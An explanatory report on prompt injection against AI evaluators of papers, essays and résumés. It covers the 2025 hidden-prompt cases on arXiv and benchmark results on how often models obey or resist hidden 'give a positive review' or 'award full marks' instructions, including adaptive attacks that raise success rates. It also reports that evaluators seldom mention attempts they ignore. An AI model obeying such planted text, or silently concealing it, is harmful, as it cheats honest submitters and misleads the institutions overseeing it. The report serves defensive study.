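# Failed attempts to manipulate AI evaluators: what they do to trust, and how institutions should respond

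## What is a failed manipulation attempt, and whose trust can it damage?

Some institutions now use language models, programs that read text and write a response to it, to help judge the papers, essays, job applications and court filings they receive. An AI evaluator is a model that scores, ranks or reviews submissions for an institution, either alone or as an aid to a human judge. Some submitters try to sway it, and the best-known method is the hidden prompt, which is text placed in a document so that a machine reads it but a person does not. The attempt fails if the score is the same as it would have been without it. Somebody may still find the text, and the discovery can change what the institution believes about the author, all the other authors and its own software, as well as what authors believe about the institution.

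### The hidden prompts of July 2025

The practice came to wide notice on 1 July 2025, when Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 research papers carried hidden prompts. All were preprints (manuscripts not yet formally peer reviewed) on arXiv, a free online archive for research papers. Most were in computer science, and their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Ten days later, the journal Nature published its own count in Gibney's *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* (2025). Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* compares the two counts and gives Nature's as 18 preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nikkei's count of institutions is much lower because it included only lead authors.

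In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2025) also found 18 hidden prompts and sorted them by type. Ten were instructions to write a favourable review, in some cases with no criticism. Three were instructions to recommend acceptance, two combined both, and three supplied an outline for the whole review, including the faults to mention. Lin ran the same searches on four other preprint servers and found none.

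The idea seems to have spread through social media. Smithsonian magazine, drawing on Nature, traces it to a November 2024 post in which a research scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia suggested hiding guidance for AI reviewers that wrote harsh reviews. One of the authors also told the computer scientist Nil Mamano that they had picked it up from a post on X, according to *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025).

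The authors disagreed about whether hiding prompts was acceptable. An associate professor at the South Korean university KAIST called the hidden prompt inappropriate and said that the paper, due to appear at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), would be withdrawn. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice to Nikkei Asia as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. Mamano's author made the same argument and had a grievance. A reviewer had turned down an earlier paper with what looked like a machine-written review and then ignored all follow-up, and the editors had not brought in anyone else. The author compared the prompt to hot sauce in a lunch that a colleague keeps stealing, because it hurts only the thief.

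Lin answers that a real trap would not help the person who sets it. An instruction to review some other paper would expose a careless reviewer just as well, but the authors chose instructions that served themselves. They also need the excuse only if someone finds the prompt, since an undiscovered prompt gets them a good review. Mamano's author had a partial reply, that a reviewer who notices an obvious trap can avoid it. But a trap can be discreet without being self-serving. Mamano describes prompts that make the model put a telltale sign in the review, such as an invented citation, and ICML's *Publication Ethics* explicitly accepts hidden prompts meant to detect AI use. The same statement calls a prompt that seeks a favourable review scientific misconduct, even though ICML 2025 forbade its reviewers to use language models. ICML reasons that an author who offers a bribe is guilty whether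 or not the reviewer is allowed to take it.

Some co-authors did not know that the papers contained hidden prompts. Frank Rudzicz of Dalhousie University in Canada, who co-authored two of the papers, said that a colleague had inserted the prompts without telling him, as Wu reported in *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* (2025).

Known cases remain few. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) examined all 2.7 million arXiv submissions with available source files up to the end of 2025. They confirmed the earlier findings and added nine submissions with instructions to AI reviewers in commented-out passages, which are not visible in the finished paper but may have been visible during review. However, the 2.7 million submissions go back to 1991, long before anyone had reason to address an AI reviewer, so the total makes the practice look rarer than it is.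 Outside research, it may be more common. A timeline in the trade publication Search Engine Journal lists a May 2026 study that found hidden prompts in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés. It also lists a US court case from that summer in which hidden instructions turned up in a filing and the plaintiff was sanctioned.

### Why a document's text can act as an instruction

An institution that uses an AI evaluator gives the model an instruction and the material to evaluate, which the model receives as one run of text. The model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Nothing in this process separates a command from the material it applies to. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, makes this its central point. If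 a recruiter tells a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a sentence telling the model to approve the candidate, both sentences are text that the model uses to predict what comes next. Security researchers call planting such a sentence prompt injection, and a hidden prompt is one form of it.

Programmers have largely fixed a similar weakness in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the user's input through a separate channel that the database never treats as commands. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because nothing inside them separates instructions from data. Defences can make an attack less likely to work or limit the damage, but some risk remains.

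Developers label each stretch of text a model receives with a role, such as the user's request or outside data, and outside data is supposed to carry no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) attributes successful injections to a failure of this scheme, in which the model treats low-authority text as if it came from a higher role. A model can therefore resist some injections and follow others under the same developer rules.

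Hiding the text is a separate act, aimed at people. It is possible because a person and a model may take in different things from the same file. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes an official trial of AI reviews for the 2026 AAAI conference, a large meeting on artificial intelligence. The trial used OpenAI's GPT-5, and according to OpenAI's documentation, such models process a PDF as both extracted text and images of the pages. The extracted text can include words that a person misses on the page.

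### Four ways an attempt can end

A manipulation attempt is anything a person puts into a submission to change its evaluation by means other than its merit, whether or not it works. Hidden prompts are the clearest case. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also count presentation and framing that shift a verdict without better scientific evidence. They admit that this boundary is hard to draw, since a clearer paper may deserve a better score.

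An attempt can work, meaning that the evaluator gives a better verdict than it would have given the same document without the added text. The evaluator can resist silently, leaving its verdict unchanged and not mentioning the attempt in its report. It can also resist and report the attempt, so that a person learns of it. Or staff or screening software can catch the attempt before it reaches the evaluator, and either strip out the text or reject the whole submission. This last outcome happened to Mamano's author. A major conference desk-rejected the paper, turning it down without a full review, and the author concluded that the organisers must be scanning for hidden prompts.

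The institution learns different things from each of these outcomes. An attempt that screening removes is evidence about the submitter and the screening, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator would have resisted it. A reported attempt is evidence about the evaluator as well. Nobody can tell success from silent resistance by the verdict alone. If a paper with a hidden prompt scores seven out of ten, it may be a good paper whose prompt had no effect, or a weak paper whose prompt worked. To find out, the institution would have to run the paper again without the hidden text, probably several times, since a model's scores can vary between runs. Even a clear difference would show only that the evaluator is sensitive to the text. As Wang and colleagues point out, it would not show that the final decision had changed.

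Where the official reviewers are human, it is also possible that no model ever read the prompt. ICML faced these uncertainties in 2025. It learned of the problem only after it had made its decisions, then searched the submissions and found a handful of hidden prompts among the accepted papers. The prompts may have helped, if some reviewers broke the ban on AI and their models obeyed, or the papers may have been good enough anyway. ICML reported the cases to its oversight committee and board but let the acceptances stand, mainly because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel.

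### Four kinds of trust

An institution has to trust the person who sent a given submission, the other submitters, and the evaluator that helps judge the submissions. The submitters also have to trust the institution. A failed manipulation attempt can lower any one of these kinds of trust without lowering the others.

Suppose an AI evaluator scores 400 grant applications for a foundation, and one contains a hidden prompt that doesn't affect its score. If the programme officer finds the prompt and knows who submitted it, she may stop trusting that applicant's budget too, while thinking no worse of the other 399 applicants or the evaluator. If the software vendor tells her that one application contained a prompt but not which one, she doesn't know whom to blame and may read all 400 more warily. If she planted the prompt herself as a test, no applicant has done anything wrong, but she now knows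 that the evaluator didn't report it and may wonder what else its reports leave out. Even if she isn't bothered by the attempt, the applicants may hear about it, learn that software scored their proposals, and think less of the foundation.

Each of these happened in 2025. Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey began a review of a paper that one of its faculty had co-authored, which concerned trust in particular submitters. (ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* for 2026 goes further and allows the conference to reject every submission by an author of such a paper, whether or not all the authors knew.) Wu also reported that the statistician Andrew Gelman, who had found several of the papers by keyword search, worried that other researchers might be making similar attempts and hiding them better. That suspicion falls on people who may have done nothing, so it is an example of suspicion spillover,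 the loss of trust in people or submissions that had no part in an attempt. Zhen Xiang, a computer scientist who had studied AI reviewing, was less concerned about the few authors than about the risk of using AI to review papers at all, so his doubt was about the evaluator.

Trust in the institution differs from the other kinds because it had often been lost before anyone hid anything. Mamano's author acted because they believed that editors would not protect authors from machine-written reviews. An institution's countermeasures can then reduce that trust further. In 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid prompts in the papers to catch reviewers who used AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the traps were effective but that, for some critics, they eroded trust.

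A remedy for one kind of damage may not repair another. For example, banning the author does not make a silent evaluator disclose more, and more disclosure does not reassure applicants who object to machine scoring itself.

### What a flag is worth

Most of this damage begins when a person or program flags a submission, and flags can be wrong. Hidden text is common and usually innocent. Pennekamp and colleagues found comments that never reach the printed page in 95% of the arXiv submissions they examined. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) reports that most hidden text on the code-sharing site GitHub consists of notes to human editors, commented-out passages and markers from software tools. While building their classifier, the researchers also ran into false alarms from documentation that quoted an injection as an example. A paper about prompt injection could set off a crude detector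 in the same way.

A false positive is an innocent submission or person that a detector flags as manipulative. To see how such errors add up, suppose that 100 of 10,000 submissions contain a manipulation attempt, about the share that Search Engine Journal gives for résumés. The detector's results in this example are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an attempt | 90 | 10 | 100 |
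| Innocent | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all submissions that contain an attempt: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of attempts that the detector flags, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged submissions that contain an attempt, which is 90 out of 288, or about 31%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent submissions that the detector flags, which is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Despite its high recall and low false positive rate, the detector is wrong about more than two thirds of the submissions it flags, because innocent submissions far outnumber attempts. With a base rate of 0.1%, the same detector's precision would drop to about 4%.

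Nobody can fill in such a table without knowing which submissions were innocent. The blog post *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* describes a test of Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged none of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before AI models could have written them, and 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The zero is a measured false positive rate, but the 14.9% is not, because nobody knew how many of the recent abstracts were AI-written. An institution that counts its own flags likewise can't tell how many are false until somebody checks them by hand.

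## How often do current AI evaluators resist, and do they say so?

An evaluator reads the whole submission, so it could itself report any text that tries to steer it. In tests from 2026, models almost never did. The most capable models usually ignored a simple hidden prompt without mentioning it, while many smaller and cheaper ones obeyed it.

### The Wharton grading study

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania had language models grade 144 papers with and without an added instruction to award full marks (*This is an Excellent Paper*, 2026). Half were student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and the rest were professional research papers, which were much longer. The models gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, for a total out of 10. The researchers anchored the scores towards the middle of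 the scale to leave room for manipulated grades to rise.

Each paper had one clean version and six manipulated ones, made by inserting one of two texts at one of three positions. Because scores vary between runs, each model graded each version ten times. The researchers tested three frontier models, the most capable then available: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They ran GPT-5.2 both with and without some reasoning before the answer, which made four set-ups and 40,320 gradings in total (144 papers × 7 versions × 10 runs × 4 set-ups). For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model.

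The added text raised the frontier models' scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. The effect was statistically significant, but the researchers consider it negligible for most grading. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed, and GPT-5.2's changed too little to matter. Gemini 3 Pro raised its scores for the longer papers by more than 10 percentage points in some versions and not at all in others. GPT-4o mini raised its scores by an average of nearly 20 percentage points, or about two points out of 10, which is enough for a mediocre paper to be graded as a good one.

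The 2.6-point average doesn't describe any actual grader. These particular texts would have been almost no concern for a university that had picked Opus 4.5, but a real problem for one that had picked Gemini 3 Pro to grade long dissertations.

### Twelve models as paper reviewers

A month later, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, that prompt injection "remains highly effective". They had 12 models each review 898 papers from NeurIPS and from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once unaltered and once with a hidden instruction to be positive. Among the papers that a model scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, the researchers counted how many scored higher with it and how many reached 8, which they treat as an acceptance-level rating.

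| Model | Version date | Score rose (range over three conferences) | Reached 8 or more (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 8–22% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 10–20% | 7–8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 12–59% | 12–58% |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 29–46% | 27–46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 36–78% | 25–68% |
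| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 75–77% | 65–71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 74–79% | 63–71% |

The twelfth model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored so many clean papers 8 or higher that only about 8 to 20 papers per conference were left to test, too few to calculate a useful rate.

A model's age and size explain less of this variation than one might expect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the newest of the twelve models and among the easiest to sway, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini are small models that mostly resisted. OpenAI's models became much more resistant between 2024 and 2026, but Google's smaller models showed no such improvement over the 11 months between the oldest and newest versions tested.

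The same model could also behave very differently across conferences. GPT-4o-mini raised its score for 96% of the low-scored papers from NeurIPS 2022, but for only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. Different rating scales probably don't fully explain the gap, because the figure was 92% for ICLR 2023, which used the same six-value scale as ICLR 2025. NeurIPS allowed every whole number from 1 to 10, so small increases may show up there but not at ICLR.

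The low rates are hard to interpret, partly because the researchers counted rises in score without subtracting falls. A paper that happened to get an unusually harsh first score will tend to score higher the second time even if nobody adds anything. The researchers set the models to be as repeatable as possible but acknowledge that some variation remains, so GPT-5.4's 7–13% may be partly noise, though noise can hardly explain Gemini's 75%. GPT-5.4-mini's 0% in the last column also partly reflects its strictness, since it scored nearly every clean paper below 8 and most would have needed a large increase to count.

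Even the models whose scores held steady may have written softer reviews. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 listed fewer faults in roughly 30–40% of the manipulated papers. If the hidden prompt caused this, an author could get a gentler review without a better score, and a test that measured only scores would wrongly count the attempt as resisted. The difference could also be due to chance, because two reviews of the same clean paper would also list different numbers of faults.

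### Why the results disagree

The two teams disagree less than their summaries suggest. In both tests, GPT-4o mini was easy to sway, Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 generation mostly resisted, and Google's models did worse than their rivals. Wanjura and colleagues' headline figure covers three flagship models, two of which barely changed their scores, while Li, Xiong and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap models. Wanjura and colleagues also averaged the change over all papers, good and bad, while Li, Xiong and colleagues counted changes among papers whose scores had plenty of room to rise.

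Document length probably explains some of the rest. Gemini 3 Pro's weakness appeared mainly in the long professional papers, and the 12-model benchmark contains only full-length research papers. Position in the document also matters, but its effect differs between models. The position that had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro was the most effective against Gemini 3 Flash.

How often graders resist depends heavily on the kind of attempt. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested five graders on 3,000 real student answers to 30 questions. They tried orders written by people, orders refined by another model, and text that gave no order but tried to shift the grader's sense of what deserves full marks. On average across all graders and attempts, 56.9% raised the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a higher score in fewer than 10% of cases when the text was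 an order, and its average score fell slightly on some question sets. When the text gave no order, it gave a higher score in 20–72% of cases, depending on the question set.

More surprisingly, GPT-5-mini mostly resisted as a paper reviewer in the 12-model benchmark, but as a grader of student answers it followed the hand-written orders in 64–99% of cases. An earlier experiment, run before most of the models discussed here existed, had hinted at this unevenness. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5-mini as a reviewer of 1,441 conference papers. General instructions to be positive had only minor effects, but instructions tailored to particular parts of the review changed the ratings substantially. Calling a model "resistant" therefore makes little sense without specifying the task and the type of manipulation.

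### Graders with and without a warning

The institution's own instructions to the evaluator matter too. Estonia plans to move its national school-leaving exams onto computers, starting in 2027. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models could help grade the essays. In a side experiment, they added one sentence demanding top marks to each of 100 randomly chosen essays by ninth-graders. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded the essays on nine criteria, for a total of up to 27 points. Its instructions did not tell it to treat the essay only as material to grade.

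The added sentence raised GPT-4.1's score for every essay, by 2 to 16 points and by 6.43 on average. That average is more than twice the model's usual error, since its total scores on ordinary ninth-grade essays differed from the average of two human graders by about 2.9 points. Karjus and colleagues present this as a small check on one model, not a systematic analysis. They expect that a human grader would catch most such sentences and that a rule in the instructions would help.

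Li, Filippov and colleagues tested rules of that kind. Manipulation succeeded less often, but its success rate stayed above 30% for most models other than Claude. Honest students' scores changed by less than 1%. A warning is therefore worth including, but an institution that relies on it alone will still have a grader that can often be manipulated.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a simulated résumé screener that gave in to every manipulation attempt when unprotected and to none when the software fenced off the applicant's text. The screener followed programmed rules, so these figures don't show how often any real model would resist.

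### When applicants compete

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models, GPT-4o-mini and the Chinese-developed DeepSeek-V3.2, to rank ten made-up résumés for an IT support job. Only one applicant can be ranked first, whereas a grader can give everyone full marks. Some of the résumés contained added text that either praised the candidate or ordered the model to prefer them.

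When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one résumé contained added text, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that résumé up by a little over four places on average. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, since a résumé among ten equals starts in place 5.5 on average. GPT-4o-mini moved the résumé up 2.4 places when the added text was an order and only 0.6 when it was praise.

The advantage shrank as more candidates added text, and it had nearly disappeared once about 80% of them did. This may sound like good news for employers, but it doesn't mean that the models had become harder to fool. Suppose that *k* of ten equally good résumés contain added text and the model obeys all of them, putting those *k* candidates on top. Their average place is then (*k* + 1)/2, so their average gain is

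5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2 places.

This gain comes to 4.5 places for one manipulator, 2.5 for five, 1 for eight and none for ten. Even a perfectly obedient model would therefore show the advantage shrinking to zero as more candidates manipulate. Honest candidates lose out, because each place one résumé gains is lost by another. With eight manipulators and an obedient model, the two honest candidates would come last.

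Hidden prompts are probably rare in real applicant pools. If only about 1% of résumés contain them, most manipulators face little or no competition from other manipulators, which is when a hidden prompt helps most.

Baxi and colleagues also tested mixed pools, in which five candidates had ten years of experience and five had only five. They report that added text was less effective on average and that weaker candidates could "occasionally" overtake stronger ones. That seems too mild for DeepSeek-V3.2, which moved a weaker candidate up 6.5 places on average when the added text was an order. Weaker candidates would normally fill places six to ten, averaging eight, so a gain of 6.5 puts one of them at or near the top.

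The simplified experiment used one job, varied quality only by years of experience, and tested two models that are no longer current. It is better evidence for a conclusion about competition than for any particular number of places.

### Silent resistance

In the Wharton trials that contained added text, frontier models mentioned it only 1.4% of the time (roughly 480 of 34,560 trials), and GPT-4o mini never did. This is the Wharton result that matters most for trust, because someone who read only the gradings would have had almost no sign that most of the papers contained a manipulation attempt.

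Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with the steadiest scores, but it mentioned the text in only 0.1% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro, the easiest of the frontier models to sway, mentioned it in nearly 3%, about as often as GPT-5.2 without reasoning. An institution therefore can't conclude from a lack of reports that its evaluator is weak or that nobody is trying to manipulate it.

The models might sometimes have stayed silent because they were asked to. One of the two added texts also asked the model not to mention it, so a model could have followed that request while refusing to give the grade the text wanted. That can't be the main explanation, though, because the other text made no such request and the models still mentioned it in only 2.3% of trials.

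A more likely reason is that the models do the task they are given, and that task doesn't include reporting injections. Models can often recognise an injection when asked. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested models on web pages, most of which contained injections that had appeared on real websites. They first asked each model whether a page contained an injection and then, separately, gave it a task on the same page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model had flagged it when asked. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a similar gap in a medical test of Gemma-3, an open model from Google. An injection made the model leave worrying findings out of its answers. A judge that saw only the answer detected this in 2 of 50 cases, but a judge that saw a written description of the model's internal state detected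 it in 49. Neither experiment involved grading, and both results concern injections that worked, so they are only indirect evidence about evaluators that resist.

Models that resist a manipulation attempt sometimes report it and sometimes don't. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) contains an example of each from models carrying out tasks on websites. Claude Sonnet 3.7 told the user that some reviews on a page looked suspicious, then completed as much of the task as it could. GPT-5 ignored an injection at every step without mentioning it. Both models fell for other injections in the benchmark, so neither example shows how the model always behaves.

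The highest reporting rate among evaluators comes from *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). The researchers inserted text into 50 rejected papers and ran them through four AI review systems built on older models. One system, which they had designed around Claude Sonnet 4, pointed out the text in only 8 of the 50 cases (16%), usually treating it as a serious ethical violation. The researchers think it helped that Claude received each page as an image as well as text, since the added words were missing from the image. The system was not especially resistant, however. Its average score rose by just 0.26 points out of 10, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.85, because some scores moved a long way and the rises and falls largely cancelled out. Other small average changes, including Wharton's, could in principle also be the result of large changes cancelling out.

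Reading an evaluator's reasons may reveal successful manipulations more often than failed ones. Li, Filippov and colleagues noticed that when a manipulation worked, the grader often explained that it was following a new instruction. A grader that ignores the instruction has no unusual score to explain, so it gives no such explanation.

### The newest models

Most of the models above already have successors. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) covers the newest evaluators with a published test. The models had to choose the better of two answers, and the worse answer came with a note addressed to the evaluator. The note led Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to reverse 2.3% of its correct verdicts and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 to reverse 0.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reversed 2.3% without reasoning and 1.1% with it. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, reversed 77.3%.

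Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer and write no text. They cost far less to run than a frontier model, which could make them attractive to an institution with thousands of submissions. Five lost fewer than 5% of their correct verdicts to the note, but the other nine lost between 17% and 49%. None of them could have reported the note, and neither could the larger models, which were limited to a verdict and a probability in this test. The results are encouraging about the best models' resistance, at least with short answers and one kind of note, but the test could not measure whether models report manipulation.

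*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tests a different kind of manipulation. It measures how AI paper reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, respond to rhetorical rewriting, which raised scores from some reviewers and lowered them from others. Wang and colleagues describe manipulation as moving from explicit commands towards changes in presentation that look like ordinary writing. A model that ignores every hidden command may still respond to those changes.

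Attackers also succeed more often when they can revise their text. In Chen and colleagues' web tests, injections in their original wording succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 0.5% of tasks and against Sonnet 5 in 2%. When an attacking program could revise the text after each failure, up to 64 times, the rates rose to 65% and 31%. Someone who submits one paper and waits months for a decision gets no such feedback, so these rates don't carry over to peer review. But the low figures for evaluators all come from texts that nobody had adapted to the model being tested.

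A search in early December 2026 found no published test of the current flagships, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, as evaluators of manipulated papers, essays or résumés. Chen and colleagues tested two close relatives, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but on web pages. The search also found no measurement of how often any model released since mid-2026 reports an attempt while grading or reviewing. Wharton's 1.4% therefore remains the best available figure, although it comes from models that their developers have since replaced.

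## What does a resisted attempt tell an institution about its evaluator?

An institution that finds a hidden prompt and sees that it had no effect has learned that somebody is trying to manipulate the evaluator and that this text did not work on this model. The attempt should usually worry the institution more than its failure reassures it, because one failure is weak evidence about the evaluator and no evidence about how many other attempts remain undetected.

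### Counting compromised verdicts

The number of verdicts that manipulation has improved is, on average,

compromised verdicts = submissions × attempt rate × success rate

The attempt rate is the share of submissions that contain a manipulation attempt, and the success rate is the share of those attempts that work. If 10,000 submissions have an attempt rate of 1%, there are 100 attempts. A success rate of 1% then results in one compromised verdict, and a success rate of 10% results in ten.

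Measured success rates vary much more than that. Subramanian found a rate of 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, at which the same institution would get one compromised verdict in every two or three rounds of 10,000 submissions. Karjus and colleagues found that an unprotected GPT-4.1 raised the score of every essay, and at that rate the institution would get 100 compromised verdicts in each round.

The attempt rate also changes over time. The 1% comes from résumés dated July 2019 to December 2025, and according to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, the rate rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The 1% seems to be an average for the whole period, so an employer who uses it today is probably underestimating the current rate. At 3%, both results in the example would triple.

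Fewer decisions than verdicts will change, since a slightly better score doesn't save a paper that was far below the bar.

### What one report is worth

To use the formula, an institution needs the attempt rate, which it might hope to estimate from the evaluator's own reports. At the 1.4% reporting rate from the Wharton study by Wanjura and colleagues, it should expect about one report for every 71 attempts (1 ÷ 0.014).

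The 100 attempts in the example would therefore produce 1.4 reports on average, and the institution would have about a 24% chance (0.986^100) of receiving none. That chance falls below 5% only with more than 200 attempts. A single report is also hard to interpret, because it is statistically compatible with anything from about 2 attempts to about 400.

Even this assumes that the 1.4% average applies. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate, an institution would get one report per 1,000 attempts, and at Gemini 3 Pro's, one per 35 to 40. Models also mentioned text in one position in the document about 40 times as often as text in the other two. An institution doesn't know what mix of attempts it is getting, so it doesn't know how many attempts each report represents.

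Drug safety specialists have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises them not to use such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary. If 99% of a population reports having had no burglaries, burglary is probably rare, but the same answer from only 10% of the population is much weaker evidence. An evaluator that mentions 1.4% of attempts has a reporting rate far below even 10%.

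### Noticed attempts are not a random sample

Suppose an institution has found 50 attempts, all of which failed. Whatever made these 50 noticeable may also be connected with their failure, and this selection problem means the institution can't conclude that nearly all attempts fail.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, measured how large the effect can be. They compared five methods for detecting prompt injections from a model's internal state, using two open models and 2,000 injections for each. They scored each method separately on injections that had worked and injections that had failed. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a method rates a random injected text as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

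On the model Qwen3.6, a method called PIShield scored 0.898 on failed injections but 0.637 on successful ones. Another method, Attention Tracker, scored 0.691 on failed injections and 0.949 on successful ones. Each of the five methods scored higher on the same kind of injection on both models, two on failed injections and three on successful ones. The researchers suggest that some methods react to the presence of an instruction, while others react to its influence on the answer.

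In a hypothetical set of 100 manipulation attempts, 90 fail and 10 succeed, so the true success rate is 10%.

| Detector | Failed attempts found | Successful attempts found | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of failures, 20% of successes | 72 | 2 | 2.7% |
| Finds 20% of failures, 80% of successes | 18 | 8 | 31% |

One detector makes the same evaluator look almost four times safer than it is, and the other makes it look three times more dangerous. Gupta and Tembey's models were summarising and answering questions, not grading, but there is no obvious reason why detectors for graders would avoid the problem. Staff have a similar problem because they are more likely to spot crude attempts. A capable model is probably also more likely to resist those, so the attempts staff find will tend to make the evaluator look safer than it is.

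### How much a run of failures proves

Now suppose that the institution has a fair sample of *n* attempts, has checked each one, and found that none worked. The success rate could still be above zero. If it is *s*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *s*)^*n*. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − *s*)^*n* = 0.05, which for small *s* gives *s* ≈ 3/*n*

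Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 failed attempts in a row, the institution can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 3%, and after 300, that it is below 1%. In the example with 100 attempts per round, a limit of 3% still allows three compromised verdicts.

The approximation doesn't work for very small samples, but the exact equation does. For a single failed attempt it gives *s* = 95%, so one resisted attempt rules out only an evaluator that nearly every attempt would manipulate.

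Waiting for enough reports to do better is impractical. At one report per 71 attempts, an institution would need about 21,000 attempts to get 300 reports. If 1% of submissions contain an attempt, that would take about 2.1 million submissions. Planting test prompts in old submissions is much quicker. It also removes the selection problem, because the institution knows about every planted attempt, including those the evaluator doesn't report.

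Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For an evaluator, a thorough search means comparing scores, because a manipulation attempt that seems to have failed may have changed the score.

The number of trials can also be misleading. The Wharton study's tens of thousands of trials used only two texts, and repeated failures with one text are weak evidence that an evaluator will resist others. Evidence about a single text may still be useful. Tianlong Chen, who worked on the résumé study, told Duke University that free templates for hidden prompts are circulating online. If many applicants copy the same few templates, an employer can test those directly, and the result will hold for as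 long as applicants keep using them.

It stops holding when people adapt. In the web tests by Chen and colleagues, the share of tasks in which an injection succeeded in its original wording was a poor guide to the share after an attacking program had revised it:

| Model | Original wording | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% |
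| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% |

Sonnet 5 did worst of these four at first and best by a wide margin after revision. An institution that chose its model based on the first test would have picked one of the others.

Defences added to a model have the same weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the defences that looked best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because the adaptive attacks ran only on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable.

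A failed adaptive attack does not prove much either, because the attacker may have been too weak. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with an automated attacker, which made no progress in most configurations. The paper left this out of its results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

### Grading again without the hidden text

The direct way to check whether an attempt worked is to remove the hidden text, evaluate the submission again and compare the scores. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses the same principle to defend AI agents, removing a piece of text to measure how much it influences a model. The comparison is difficult to interpret because scores also change when an unaltered submission is evaluated again.

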